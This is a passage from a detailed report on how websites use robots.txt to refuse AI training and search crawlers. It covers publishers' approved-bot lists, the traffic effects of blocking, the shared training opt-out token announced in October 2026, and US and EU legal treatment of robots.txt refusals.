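| OAI-SearchBot | Search | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | User requests | 4.3% | 1.7% |

At least 5.5% of the sites refuse GPTBot but don't refuse OAI-SearchBot by name. They make up about two thirds of the sites that refuse GPTBot. Zyte interprets such differences as commercial decisions, since search bots can send readers to a site and training bots can't. That is probably true of many owners, but GPTBot is about a year older than OAI-SearchBot, so an owner who last edited robots.txt in early 2024 couldn't have named the search bot.

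Startups rarely block AI training or search crawlers. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurement of visibility in AI answers, checked 569 startup sites on October 7, 2026. Eighteen blocked a training crawler from at least one common page, and 15 of those allowed all the AI search crawlers. Only three sites blocked a search crawler. GPTBot's name appeared in 98 files, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the six pages checked.

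News publishers refuse AI bots far more often and distinguish less between them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that in May 2025, 52.5% of reputable news sites disallowed GPTBot and 45.3% disallowed ChatGPT-User. When these sites named an AI bot, they almost always closed the whole site to it. Press Gazette reports that 32 of the 50 biggest news sites permitted Perplexity-User and 24 permitted ChatGPT-User. Harry Clarkson-Bennett of the Telegraph said publishers block AI bots because "there's almost no value exchange".

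Some publishers treat training crawlers differently from search crawlers. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) compared how 9,611 news and media publishers treated different bots from the same company. The share of publishers that refused training was higher than the share that refused search, by 18 percentage points among outlets with high ratings for factual reporting and by 4 points among those with low ratings.

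### Choices and defaults

A robots.txt rule doesn't always reflect a decision by the site's owner. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reaches its headline figure by counting a further 27.2% of the sites in its sample as closed to AI bots because a wildcard rule bans all bots. Zyte acknowledges that it can't tell whether these owners meant to refuse AI or had kept an old setting.

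The 27.2% also looks too high. A site that bans all bots also blocks Google's crawler unless the file names Googlebot as an exception. Zyte found that only 30.7% of its sites name any particular bot, and 14.5% name AI bots, either to block or to allow them. At most 16.2% could therefore be in the wildcard group and have an exception for Googlebot. That would mean at least 11% of these popular sites block Google. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only 4.0% of the sites it examined blocked Googlebot at the root. The samples differ, but Zyte may have counted some wildcard rules that close only part of a site. Its 12.7% for named refusals is a safer figure.

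A rule that names a specific bot may still have come from a hosting service. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), Meng Liu of Washington University in St. Louis identified 14,638 sites that block Google-Extended. (Meng Liu is not the lead author of the 2025 robots.txt audit.) About 9,200 of these sites, nearly two thirds, got the rule from Cloudflare's managed file. The owners of the other 5,400 or so wrote it themselves, and this group includes nearly all the large sites. Site owners who switched on Cloudflare's file may well have wanted to refuse AI training, but Cloudflare chose which names to include.

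Simple tools can also make owners' choices less precise. Zhu reports that training bots were refused more often than search bots after OpenAI named GPTBot in August 2023. The gap narrowed after Cloudflare introduced its one-click block in July 2024, as refusals of search bots caught up. The block made refusal simpler, but it covered AI crawlers as a class, so an owner who only wanted to stop training could easily refuse search too.

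None of the training blocks in Mehri and colleagues' sample of startups came from a Cloudflare-managed section, and only one of the 496 files they could read had the markers of such a section.

Owners who write their own lists often include names that are no longer useful. In May 2025, 43.6% of the reputable news sites disallowed anthropic-ai and 41.8% disallowed Claude-Web, about as many as the 42.2% that disallowed ClaudeBot. Of the three, Anthropic's current documentation mentions only ClaudeBot. Old names do no harm, but they suggest that some publishers copy long lists without checking what each bot does.

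### From block lists to approved lists

A publisher that refuses bots one at a time is always behind. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, while the reputable news sites named an average of 15.5. An approved list reverses the default. A newspaper that wants Google and ChatGPT search but no other bots could write:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
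Allow: /
```

The first group also covers bots that don't exist yet. If an AI company launches NewBot next month, the newspaper has already refused it.

The Atlantic adopted a list of approved bots in late 2025, and the magazine publisher People Inc. did the same at the start of 2026. Reuters and Time decided to refuse bots by default in May 2026, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Dow Jones made the same change that month at its consumer news sites, including the Wall Street Journal, but this wasn't widely known until Deck (2026) reported it on November 24 in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. The practice is still rare, as Known Agents found that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites refuse all bots by default.

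These publishers mainly want AI companies to negotiate. Josh London of Reuters said that access to its content "must be earned", and Dow Jones said it is using its new rules to tell third parties that they must deal with it directly. Reuters approves a bot if it comes with a license, brings readers, helps the site work or supports advertising. Time approves about 70 bots, including some that keep its website running.

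The Wall Street Journal approves more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with the Journal's parent company, News Corp. The relationship with OpenAI seems to matter more here than what each bot does. Separate names are still useful for approving a search bot from a company that has no license.

Publishers also want to spend less on serving bots. Known Agents estimates that bots account for about 34% of page views across more than 5,000 sites, and that 29% of those bots are AI-related. Alphonse Hardel of Reuters said the savings from blocking bots can almost pay for a vendor that blocks them.

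An approved list also gives a publisher a clear record of who has permission. Any bot that isn't on the list lacks permission, and Reuters expects this to help it identify unauthorized scraping and discuss enforcement. If a publisher uses a block list instead, an AI company might say that the publisher never refused its new bot.

Reuters acknowledges that the list is still just a request if it exists only in robots.txt. People Inc. also enforces its list with technical blocks. When it switched from a block list, the number of user agents it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. argues that even an imperfect block is worthwhile because it slows scrapers down and makes them pay for ways around it.

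Mistakes are more disruptive with an approved list than with a block list, because forgetting a bot may stop something from working rather than just let the bot in. People Inc. broke its email syndication for about five minutes because it hadn't approved the programs that check links before publication. An approved list can also admit a bot the owner didn't intend to let in. The newspaper's file above approves Googlebot but has no group for Applebot, so under Apple's policy Applebot may enter too.

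### What a refusal costs

Chatbots bring publishers few readers. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from the analytics company Chartbeat for the year to December 2025. Page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views from other sites. Page views from Google Search fell 34% over the same period.

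A site that blocks a search bot or user fetcher can lose much of the little traffic it gets from AI assistants. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, compared changes in Perplexity traffic across 8,082 news sites as publishers blocked PerplexityBot or Perplexity-User at different times, and found that blocking cut visits from Perplexity by 46–48%. A site that had been getting 1,000 visits a month from Perplexity would lose about 470. The study relies on estimated traffic, which may be imprecise for such a small source, and other assistants may respond differently to a block.

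It is plausible that about half the visits remain, because an assistant can often get information about a page without fetching it. For example, OpenAI may still show a bare link to a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* studied the top 50 news sites and found that 82.4% of those that blocked OAI-SearchBot still appeared among AI citations, as did 70.6% of those that blocked ChatGPT-User.

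BuzzStream, which sells software for digital public relations, calls it a myth that blocking AI crawlers prevents citations. Its data don't show whether blocking reduces the number of citations. A site that went from 1,000 citations to one would still count as cited, and the study has no figures from before the blocks. Some of the citations came from Google's AI products, which don't depend on OpenAI's bots. When ChatGPT cited a blocked site, it might have used an older copy or another company's search results.

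*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) gives a more worrying estimate for publishers. It covers 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which eventually blocked AI bots, and compares sites that had just started blocking with those that had not. The first version reported that blocking reduced total traffic by 23% and human traffic by 14%. An April 2026 revision estimates a loss of about 7% of weekly visits within six weeks.

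There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figure. Three sources of traffic data give similar estimates, but in the main analysis only one estimate is clearly different from zero, and its source may count some bots as visitors. The loss is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Among the 500 largest news sites, those outside the top 50 showed no clear loss.

The size of the loss is also hard to explain. The main analysis covers a period before May 2024, when AI assistants sent publishers very few readers, so lost links couldn't account for a 7% drop in visits. Zhao and Berman suggest that assistants mentioned the blocked newspapers less often and fewer people then thought to visit them. But many early blocks named only GPTBot, and blocking a training crawler doesn't change what existing models have learned, so it is unlikely to noticeably reduce a newspaper's audience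 within six weeks.

Their analysis doesn't separate training bots from search bots. According to Liu, Yu-Kai Lin did separate them in a 2026 paper, and found that news sites fell in traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler but not after blocking its training crawler. If that holds up, it is a strong argument for separate names, because publishers could refuse training without losing readers.

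Reuters says it has seen no fall in traffic since it began refusing bots by default. It had monitored bots for two years and knew which ones it could block without losing revenue, so its experience doesn't show that other publishers can safely block everything. An executive at a Digiday publishing summit said their search team had noticed more readers arriving from AI assistants and had asked colleagues not to block the bots.

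### Staying in Google's AI answers

Google opened its Search generative AI control to all websites on August 31, 2026. The control is a good way to test whether owners who refuse training also want their sites removed from AI answers. To find sites that had used it, Liu checked which ones kept their place in ordinary results but disappeared from AI Overviews.

Almost no sites that block AI crawlers used the setting to stop appearing as sources. Liu compared about 22,000 of these sites with 180,000 that don't block AI crawlers, using Google results for 129,000 search terms. A week after the setting opened, more than 99.5% of the AI-blocking sites with enough data were still appearing as sources, and by mid-November there was still no sign of sites leaving. Publishers and news sites that had written their own rule against Google-Extended were cited about as often as before, relative to sites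 that blocked no AI crawlers.

Liu can't see the setting itself, and a site that excluded only one section could be hard to detect. But one marketing firm, Zyppy, said publicly that it had opted out for most of September. It kept its place in ordinary results, and its citations disappeared from Liu's data as expected.

Owners may have stayed because a site gains little by leaving on its own, or because they were waiting to see what happened to others. Liu cites two experiments in which AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on searches where they appeared, so publishers might still be better off if they all left together. The low take-up doesn't show that publishers are happy with the arrangement, and eleven weeks is a short time to judge it.

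### Which news sites refuse, and what this does to answers

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI bot from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. Zhu similarly found that 47% of highly rated outlets restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of poorly rated ones.

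The difference is smaller for blocking at the server. When the researchers requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites appeared to block the requests. The gap was wider for blocking both ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, which 16.9% of the reputable sites and 9.8% of the misinformation sites did. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to AI companies than their robots.txt files suggest, although some of these blocks may be general security measures.

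If AI companies obey robots.txt, they will have fewer reliable news articles to train on unless they license them. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues worry that misinformation could then make up a larger share of the training data. They had no access to any company's training data, so they couldn't check whether this has happened. But developers can filter out poor sources, and reputable publishers such as News Corp have sold them access to their content.

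There is better evidence about the sources that assistants send people to. For each AI company, Zhou and colleagues averaged the factual ratings of the news sites that had not refused its search bots or user fetchers. As publishers opted out, the average fell for ChatGPT and Perplexity but stayed roughly the same for Gemini. Relatively few publishers had refused Claude or Grok, xAI's assistant, so the set of news sites open to each changed little.

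Yet in 2025, all five assistants sent readers to more reliable news sites, on average, than ordinary search did. The assistants scored between 1.68 and 2.18 on a scale where lower is better, while search scored 2.50. These scores rate the sites people visited, not the accuracy of the assistants' answers, which can misreport a good source. But the scores suggest that the assistants' tendency to link to reliable sources has so far outweighed the loss of some of the best ones.

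Smaller publishers gain little when a large one blocks Perplexity. Zhou and colleagues found that when a site did so, the readers it lost went mostly to other sites of similar size. Large publishers block Perplexity most often, so their large competitors benefit most. Perplexity's traffic was already much more concentrated on a few sites than ordinary search traffic, and this blocking concentrates it further.

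## The shared training opt-out announced in October 2026

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honor a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. Kevin Kelley, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the specification, said the same day that Anthropic had started building support for it. Because the signal names a use instead of a bot, a website owner can refuse training with one group of rules, which every company that supports the signal should follow. As of early December, none of the four companies has said that its support is live.

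### How the signal works

Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes a "policy token", a name that an owner writes on a user-agent line but that no bot sends. It works much like Google-Extended, except that any company can choose to read it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
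Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A company applies the ordinary path rules to this group. The page /news/today.html matches only "Disallow: /", so the owner refuses training on it. The page /press-kit/logo.html matches both lines, and "/press-kit/" takes precedence because it is the longer match, at 11 characters. Kelley treats this as a preference in favor of training on the press kit, not just the absence of a refusal.

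A bot without its own group follows the wildcard group, but the wildcard never matches the token, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026). A file without a group for the token therefore expresses no shared training preference.

| Rules in robots.txt | Who may crawl the site | Training preference under Kelley's draft |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every bot | None |
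| Wildcard group, "Disallow: /" | No bot without its own group | None |
| GPTBot group, "Disallow: /" | Every bot except GPTBot | None |
| Token group, "Disallow: /" | Every bot | Against, for the whole site |
| Token group from the example | Every bot | Against, except for the press kit |

OpenAI will still treat the GPTBot rule in the third row as a refusal, but the rule doesn't signal a refusal to other companies. A publisher that allows only approved bots and blocks all others with a wildcard rule also needs to add the token group. Without it, the approved bots' operators get no shared signal about training.

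The last two rows could easily confuse owners. "Disallow" under a bot's name asks the bot not to fetch a page, while "Disallow" under the token asks companies not to train on the page after they fetch it. If a newspaper adds the token group and removes its GPTBot rule, GPTBot can request every article again. An owner who wants fewer requests still needs rules for individual bots or a block at the network level.

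Kelley accepted this double meaning to leave the format of robots.txt unchanged. Sasson notes that Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognize, so a new kind of line would have no effect there until Google changed its parser. But a group with an unfamiliar name is already valid. The token lets owners express a preference about use in a file that was designed for crawling.

### What each company promised

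| Company | Start date | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None given, but work has started | Training, with no further details |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training future Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Training, with a separate setting for grounding |

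Reports disagree about Anthropic's support. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, writes that the company is rolling out support now, while Sasson writes that it had announced nothing by October 30. Both seem to be describing Kelley's email to an IETF mailing list. Kelley wrote that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft", but gave no date and warned that support across its services would take time. Anthropic has therefore committed to support only through an engineer's email, and there is no evidence yet that it applies the signal. Owners who refuse training should keep their rules for Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

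OpenAI limits its promise to foundation models, as it does for GPTBot. It hasn't explained what it will do if a site refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot by name. Until it does, an owner should give the token and GPTBot the same rules.

Google's version has the widest effect. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes John Mueller's explanation that Google will treat a refusal as though the site had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the file mentions Google-Extended itself. Because that older token also covers grounding, a newspaper that uses the shared signal to refuse training will also disappear from grounded answers in the Gemini app. It could write this instead:

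```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

The newspaper would then stay eligible for Gemini's answers and the clicks they bring, but Google could train on its articles, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft still should not. This suits a publisher with a licensing deal with Google. It doesn't help one that wants Gemini to cite its articles without Google training on them, because Google doesn't offer that option. Neither version affects AI Overviews, which have their own control in Search Console.

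### Microsoft's new settings

Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, reports that Microsoft will let website owners refuse training, grounding or both without losing their place in ordinary Bing results. A newspaper could stop Microsoft from training models on its articles and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite them.

Owners set the grounding preference page by page, and Microsoft assumes that they allow grounding unless they refuse. A third value, DisallowExtended, lets Microsoft use a page in its own products but not in Web IQ, a grounding service that it sells to other businesses. This is useful because most companies' controls don't let an owner accept a company's own assistant while refusing the customers it passes pages to. Owners can also set the training preference for a single page, and that setting overrides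 robots.txt for the page.

The new settings replace two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache. As explained in Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*, the company adapted these tags to let owners limit the use of their pages in Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, and in training. The change has four dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | Sites still using the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools |
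| February 1, 2027 | Microsoft starts honoring the new preferences as it crawls |
| March 1, 2027 | The old tags stop counting as refusals of training or grounding |
| September 30, 2027 | The temporary preferences expire |

Abu-Fadel says the old tags retire on February 1, while Schwartz and Sasson both say March 1. In their more detailed timelines, the new preferences start a month before the old ones end, which probably explains the confusion.

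On some sites, however, the old tags could stop working before March. Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores all the old tags there. If a newspaper has NoArchive on 10,000 pages and adds new preferences to 500 of them in February, Microsoft would ignore the tag on the other 9,500 and could use those pages for grounding.

The shared robots.txt group might have the same effect, because Microsoft is adopting it as one way to state the new training preference. Sasson's advice to add the group immediately could therefore be risky for sites that rely on the old tags. These sites should first record the temporary preference, once that becomes possible, and prepare new settings for all their tagged pages.

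### The wider standard and Cloudflare's signals

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, has been working on a broader system for nearly two years. It has adopted two drafts. One defines the uses that an owner can allow or refuse, and the other explains how to attach those preferences to pages. Illyes and Thomson give this example of a refusal in robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
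```

A server can also send the same preference in a header with each page. This matters when preferences differ between pages or when software never reads robots.txt.

If the newspaper puts the Content-Usage line in the wildcard group and also has a group for Googlebot, it must repeat the line in the Googlebot group, or Google will find no preference. Kelley's token avoids this repetition. One of Kelley's aims was to let owners state a preference without restating their existing rules.

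Illyes and Thomson also state that a new preference applies to a page only after a crawler has read the new robots.txt and fetched the page again. If a crawler collects an article on Monday and the newspaper refuses training on Tuesday, the crawler's copy keeps Monday's preference until the crawler has done both. A newspaper that changes its mind would therefore want crawlers to fetch its articles again, but a disallow rule for the bot would prevent that.

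Cloudflare introduced a similar system, Content Signals, in September 2025. A site states its preferences in a robots.txt line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". A third signal, ai-input, covers grounding and other uses of a page as input to a model. Cloudflare added the example line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, so the system quickly became common. But the number of sites that publish a signal doesn't measure how many AI companies act on it, and parsers that ignore unfamiliar lines will ignore Content-Signal lines too.

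| | Kelley's token | AIPREF drafts | Content Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an owner can name | Training | Training, AI use, search | Training, AI input, search |
| Where the owner states them | robots.txt | robots.txt or a page's header | robots.txt |
| Can one statement cover bots that have their own groups? | Yes | Not in robots.txt | Not if bots read the line as part of its group |
| Formal standing | One person's submission to the IETF | Adopted by the working group, unfinished | Cloudflare's own policy |

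AIPREF is behind schedule. Its charter, reproduced in *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, set August 2026 as the target for submitting both documents for publication. In September, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that its text did not reflect consensus. The group has come closest to agreeing on training, the only use that Kelley's draft covers.

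### Why search and AI use were harder to define

Training is relatively easy to define because it changes a model in a specific way. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 version covered training or fine-tuning a "foundation model", which left some doubt about whether a given model was large and general enough to count. The September 2026 version covers any use of a page to "modify the learned parameters" of a generative AI model. It excludes models that only perform tasks such as ranking or classification, so the newspaper's refusal would not apply to a company that trains a spam filter on its articles.

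Search is harder to define because results pages now mix links with AI-written text. The December version allowed only links and word-for-word excerpts. The September version also permits translation and reading aloud, but it still requires a link and excludes summaries. Under that definition, an owner who allows search has not agreed to appear in AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of Search.

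Search engines also train models for their own internal use. Keller and Thomson let the search category override the others, so if a site allows search but refuses AI training, a search engine can still train a model on its pages, as long as the model serves only the permitted kind of search. This partly addresses Google's warning to the UK regulator that refusals could make its ranking worse, but it doesn't cover a model that both ranks pages and writes AI Overviews.

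The category called "AI use" is the most disputed. Keller and Thomson's August 2026 version didn't include it, and the September version defines it as using a page as input to a generative model when the user hasn't directly provided the page. Three ordinary requests show the difficulty:

- A user copies an article's text into an assistant. The user has provided the page, so this isn't AI use.
- A user asks about heat pumps, and the assistant chooses ten pages to read. This is AI use.
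- A user pastes the article's address and asks for a summary. The group hasn't decided whether a link counts as providing the page.

The last case repeats the dispute over user fetchers. If a link counts, an owner's refusal of AI use will not apply to ChatGPT-User or Claude-User when someone pastes an address. If it doesn't, the owner can object to a request that Perplexity and Google regard as no different from opening a browser. Either answer would give one side a strong reason to oppose the draft.

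Another change affects archives and researchers. The December version listed purposes that might justify ignoring a preference, including accessibility, research and preservation. Keller and Thomson had removed the list by August, and the newer versions take no position on when a preference may be ignored. An archive can still decide for itself, but it could no longer cite the standard in support.

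### Objections to the announcement

Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, argues that the draft omits the choice that matters most now. Google and Microsoft together run almost the entire web search market and could have supported a simple way to accept search while refusing training. AIPREF had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search that Kelley could have used. Cooper also notes that the industry has shifted its attention from training to inference, which is when a finished model produces answers and includes grounding.

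Google replies that the token gives owners early access to the training definition while discussions about the rest continue. That is a fair reason to start with training, particularly since an untested search definition could affect search results unexpectedly. But it doesn't explain why owners must still use separate controls for grounding at Google and Microsoft, which is a smaller version of the problem the shared signal is meant to solve.

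Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, objects that four companies backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Abu-Fadel quotes Springer as calling this "the antithesis" of the standards process. SPUR is a publisher coalition that develops standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. It gained more than 40 members in October, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026).

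Anyone can submit a draft like Kelley's, and more than 1,000 arrive each year. Cooper thinks this one may become the standard in practice because of its supporters, even if the working group later prefers another design. Companies do often adopt internet protocols before a standards body approves them, as robot authors did with robots.txt. But Koster's mailing list included people who ran websites, while the four companies chose a draft by one of their own engineers. Three of them have taken an active part in AIPREF. OpenAI said the announcement strengthened its "continued participation", but Cooper describes its contributions so far as minimal.

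Springer also reads the draft as permitting training unless a publisher refuses. Springer is right about the practical effect, although a missing group technically expresses no preference, and Keller and Thomson's vocabulary lets each company decide what to do when it finds no preference. The companies already treat the absence of a rule in robots.txt as permission to crawl, and none of them has offered to seek consent from sites that lack the new group, which currently include nearly every website.

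Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent publishers, calls the token "window dressing". The companies haven't promised to stop buying pages from scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl, so they might still train a model on a copy of a page whose owner has opted out. Bannister still considers the token one more useful option among many. It would be more useful if the companies agreed to check the original site's preference before training on anyone's copy of a page. They could do this fairly easily when a dataset records each page's address, as Common Crawl's does, but not when someone has reposted an article elsewhere.

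Meta hasn't committed to the signal. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said only that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. This matters because owners who block Meta's training crawler may also block other uses of their pages. The site that published Sasson's article also reported that new terms, effective on October 30, give Meta the right to crawl and train on the websites of businesses that use its products. Even if Meta later adopted the signal, those terms might override the robots.txt preference of a business that had agreed to them, since AIPREF's vocabulary allows contracts to take priority.

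Abu-Fadel also cites data from ScalePost, which measures publishers' visibility in AI services. ScalePost found that only 0.15% of about a billion requests by the four companies' crawlers over 30 days were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or around 1,000 a day for each of some 50 publisher properties, which is plenty for crawlers to pick up a new rule. The figure doesn't show whether each crawler checked often enough, or what its operator did afterwards.

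### What the signal repairs

For now, the token saves owners little work. An owner who refuses training at all four companies currently has to list three names in robots.txt, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended, and has no equivalent for Microsoft. The token replaces those three names and also covers Microsoft. Owners still need separate rules for companies that haven't adopted it, including Meta, Amazon and Apple.

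The benefit grows if more companies join. An owner who writes the group once also refuses training by any company that adopts the signal later, even if the owner has never heard of that company or its crawler. The refusal also still applies if OpenAI replaces GPTBot with a bot of another name. The signal therefore corrects the main weakness of a block list without the risks of an approved list.

The token also lets owners refuse training by a company with a mixed crawler while staying in that company's search results. Separate crawlers are therefore less necessary for stating a choice about training, but owners still can't easily check whether the operator respects that choice, because the server log looks the same either way. AIPREF won't provide a way to check, since its charter excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training.

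Once the companies support the opt-out, researchers could try to test whether developers follow it by adapting Seiden and colleagues' canary test. They could put invented details on two sets of pages, allow training on one set and refuse it on the other, and see which details later models reproduce. If a model reproduced only the details from the permitted pages, that would be good evidence that its developer had followed the signal. If it reproduced details from the refused pages, the result would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have obtained them from someone else's copy.

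## What courts and EU rules make of a robots.txt refusal

A refusal in robots.txt carries more legal weight in the European Union than in the United States. In December 2025 a US judge held that a bot doesn't break the law against getting around access controls merely by ignoring the file. EU copyright law lets companies copy openly available pages for automated analysis, which probably includes AI training, unless the owner refuses in a form that software can read. A line in robots.txt can therefore take away that permission. Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules before AI companies had separate bots for training, search and user requests, and courts have said little about how the rules apply to each.

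### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 media brands, including CNET, IGN and Mashable, and mostly publishes without a paywall. It sued OpenAI for copying its articles into training data even though its robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot. According to Courthouse News, the company alleges that GPTBot's activity on some of its sites spiked despite the rule. No court has tested that allegation, and GPTBot obeyed complete bans in both of the main experiments of 2024 and 2025. But Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, had to assume at this stage that the company's account was true.

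Besides suing for copyright infringement, Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumventing a technological measure, which the DMCA forbids. It had to show two things:

- **Robots.txt "effectively controls access" to its articles.** A measure does this if, in normal operation, a visitor can get in only by applying information, or a process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority.
- **OpenAI "circumvented" it.** The statute's definition covers descrambling and decrypting, and also avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure.

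A password meets the first condition because a reader can't get a newspaper's /members/list.html without entering something that the newspaper issued. A disallow rule has no such requirement.

Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed the claim on two grounds. He wrote that robots.txt no more controls access to a page than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. He also held that ignoring a request isn't circumvention, because circumvention requires disabling or voiding the control, much like breaking into a computer.

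The first reason is enough to defeat the claim, and it is hard to dispute, especially since the robots.txt standard states that its rules don't authorize access. The second is more debatable, because "avoid" and "bypass" are broad words and a bot that skips the file could be said to do both.

Ziff Davis relied on *Healthcare Advocates*, a 2007 case in which a court treated robots.txt as a technological measure. The case involved the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The archive obeyed the file and blocked access to the pages it covered, so users couldn't see them. Stein found that this made the case different, and the earlier court had warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general.

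Before Stein dismissed the claim, Ziff Davis had asked to add allegations about OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, industry practice, and OpenAI's changes to how GPTBot handles the file. Stein refused in a second *Opinion & Order* (2025). According to MLex's *Ziff Davis denied another chance in US copyright case against OpenAI* (2025), he considered the changes futile because even the new allegations showed that robots.txt doesn't control access. If he is right, this claim doesn't depend on how many companies obey the file or whether OpenAI knew what the publisher wanted.

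Other district judges don't have to follow Stein, and an appeals court could disagree with him.

### What a US publisher can still claim

The rest of the lawsuit largely survived:

| Claim | Result in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Copyright infringement, through training and through ChatGPT's answers | Continues; OpenAI didn't ask the judge to dismiss it |
| Contributory copyright infringement | Continues |
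| Removing copyright information, such as an author's name, and distributing copies without it | Continues |
| Circumventing robots.txt | Dismissed |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed |
| Trademark dilution | Partly dismissed |

The copyright claims matter most, and a publisher can bring them even if it never created a robots.txt file. OpenAI can argue in its defense that training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without consent. The circumvention claim would have given Ziff Davis a case about access, separate from the fair use dispute.

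Stein dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect essentially the same rights. A state claim survives only if it includes an extra element, and he found none in the allegation that OpenAI had used articles without paying. Earlier rulings on AI training had reached the same result, according to Barry Sookman's blog (2025).

A contract claim could run into the same problem. The publisher might answer that a broken promise is the extra element, but US courts have disagreed about whether that is enough. The publisher would also have to show that the AI company made a promise, and fetching an open page from a site with a robots.txt file isn't obviously an agreement to anything. Trespass is a better fit for a complaint about server load, but the publisher would usually need evidence that the bot impaired its servers. That may be difficult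 if the bot made a few thousand requests a month.

### When the site uses a real block

Under Stein's reasoning, the result could be different if a site refuses to send the page. If an AI company's bot enters a stolen password at a login page, both parts of the test are probably met, because the password controls access and the company has taken an active step to defeat it.

The law is less clear when a newspaper blocks GPTBot by name but leaves its articles open to everyone else. If the bot stops when blocked, nobody has circumvented anything. If the company returns with a bot that identifies itself as a browser, the newspaper can argue that the company bypassed a working control by giving false information. The company can reply that anyone with a browser may read the article, so the block excludes one name but doesn't control access. Judges have disagreed over SearchGuard, Google's barrier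 against automated searches. One in Stein's court let Reddit's claim proceed, while one in California dismissed Google's.

A service that enforces robots.txt at the network, such as Cloudflare's Robotcop, puts a newspaper in a position closer to the one in *Healthcare Advocates*. The file is still only a list of requests, but another system uses it to refuse visitors. A publisher would do better to rely on that system than on the file.

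### The EU exception and the right to opt out

EU law reaches robots.txt through copyright. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market defines text and data mining broadly, as the use of any "automated analytical technique" to extract information, such as patterns or trends, from digital material. Article 4 of the directive applies to a newspaper's article in three steps:

1. A company normally needs permission to copy the article.
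2. It doesn't need permission if it has lawful access to the article and copies it for text and data mining. This covers commercial companies too.
3. It needs permission again if the newspaper has expressly reserved its rights in an appropriate way. For material on the open web, the directive gives machine-readable means as the example.

Despite the reservation, the company may still mine the content if it has a license or another legal ground for the copy. Article 3 provides one such ground for research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, and it has no opt-out. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, notes that the directive predates the public release of generative AI tools like ChatGPT.

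Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright?* (2026) describes "broad agreement" that training a model counts as text and data mining. Bitkom represents Germany's digital industry, which benefits from that reading. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the exceptions for mining don't cover everything developers do. Any copyright exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm its owner. Publishers can argue that a model that competes with their articles fails the last two conditions.

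### Kneschke v. LAION and machine-readable refusals

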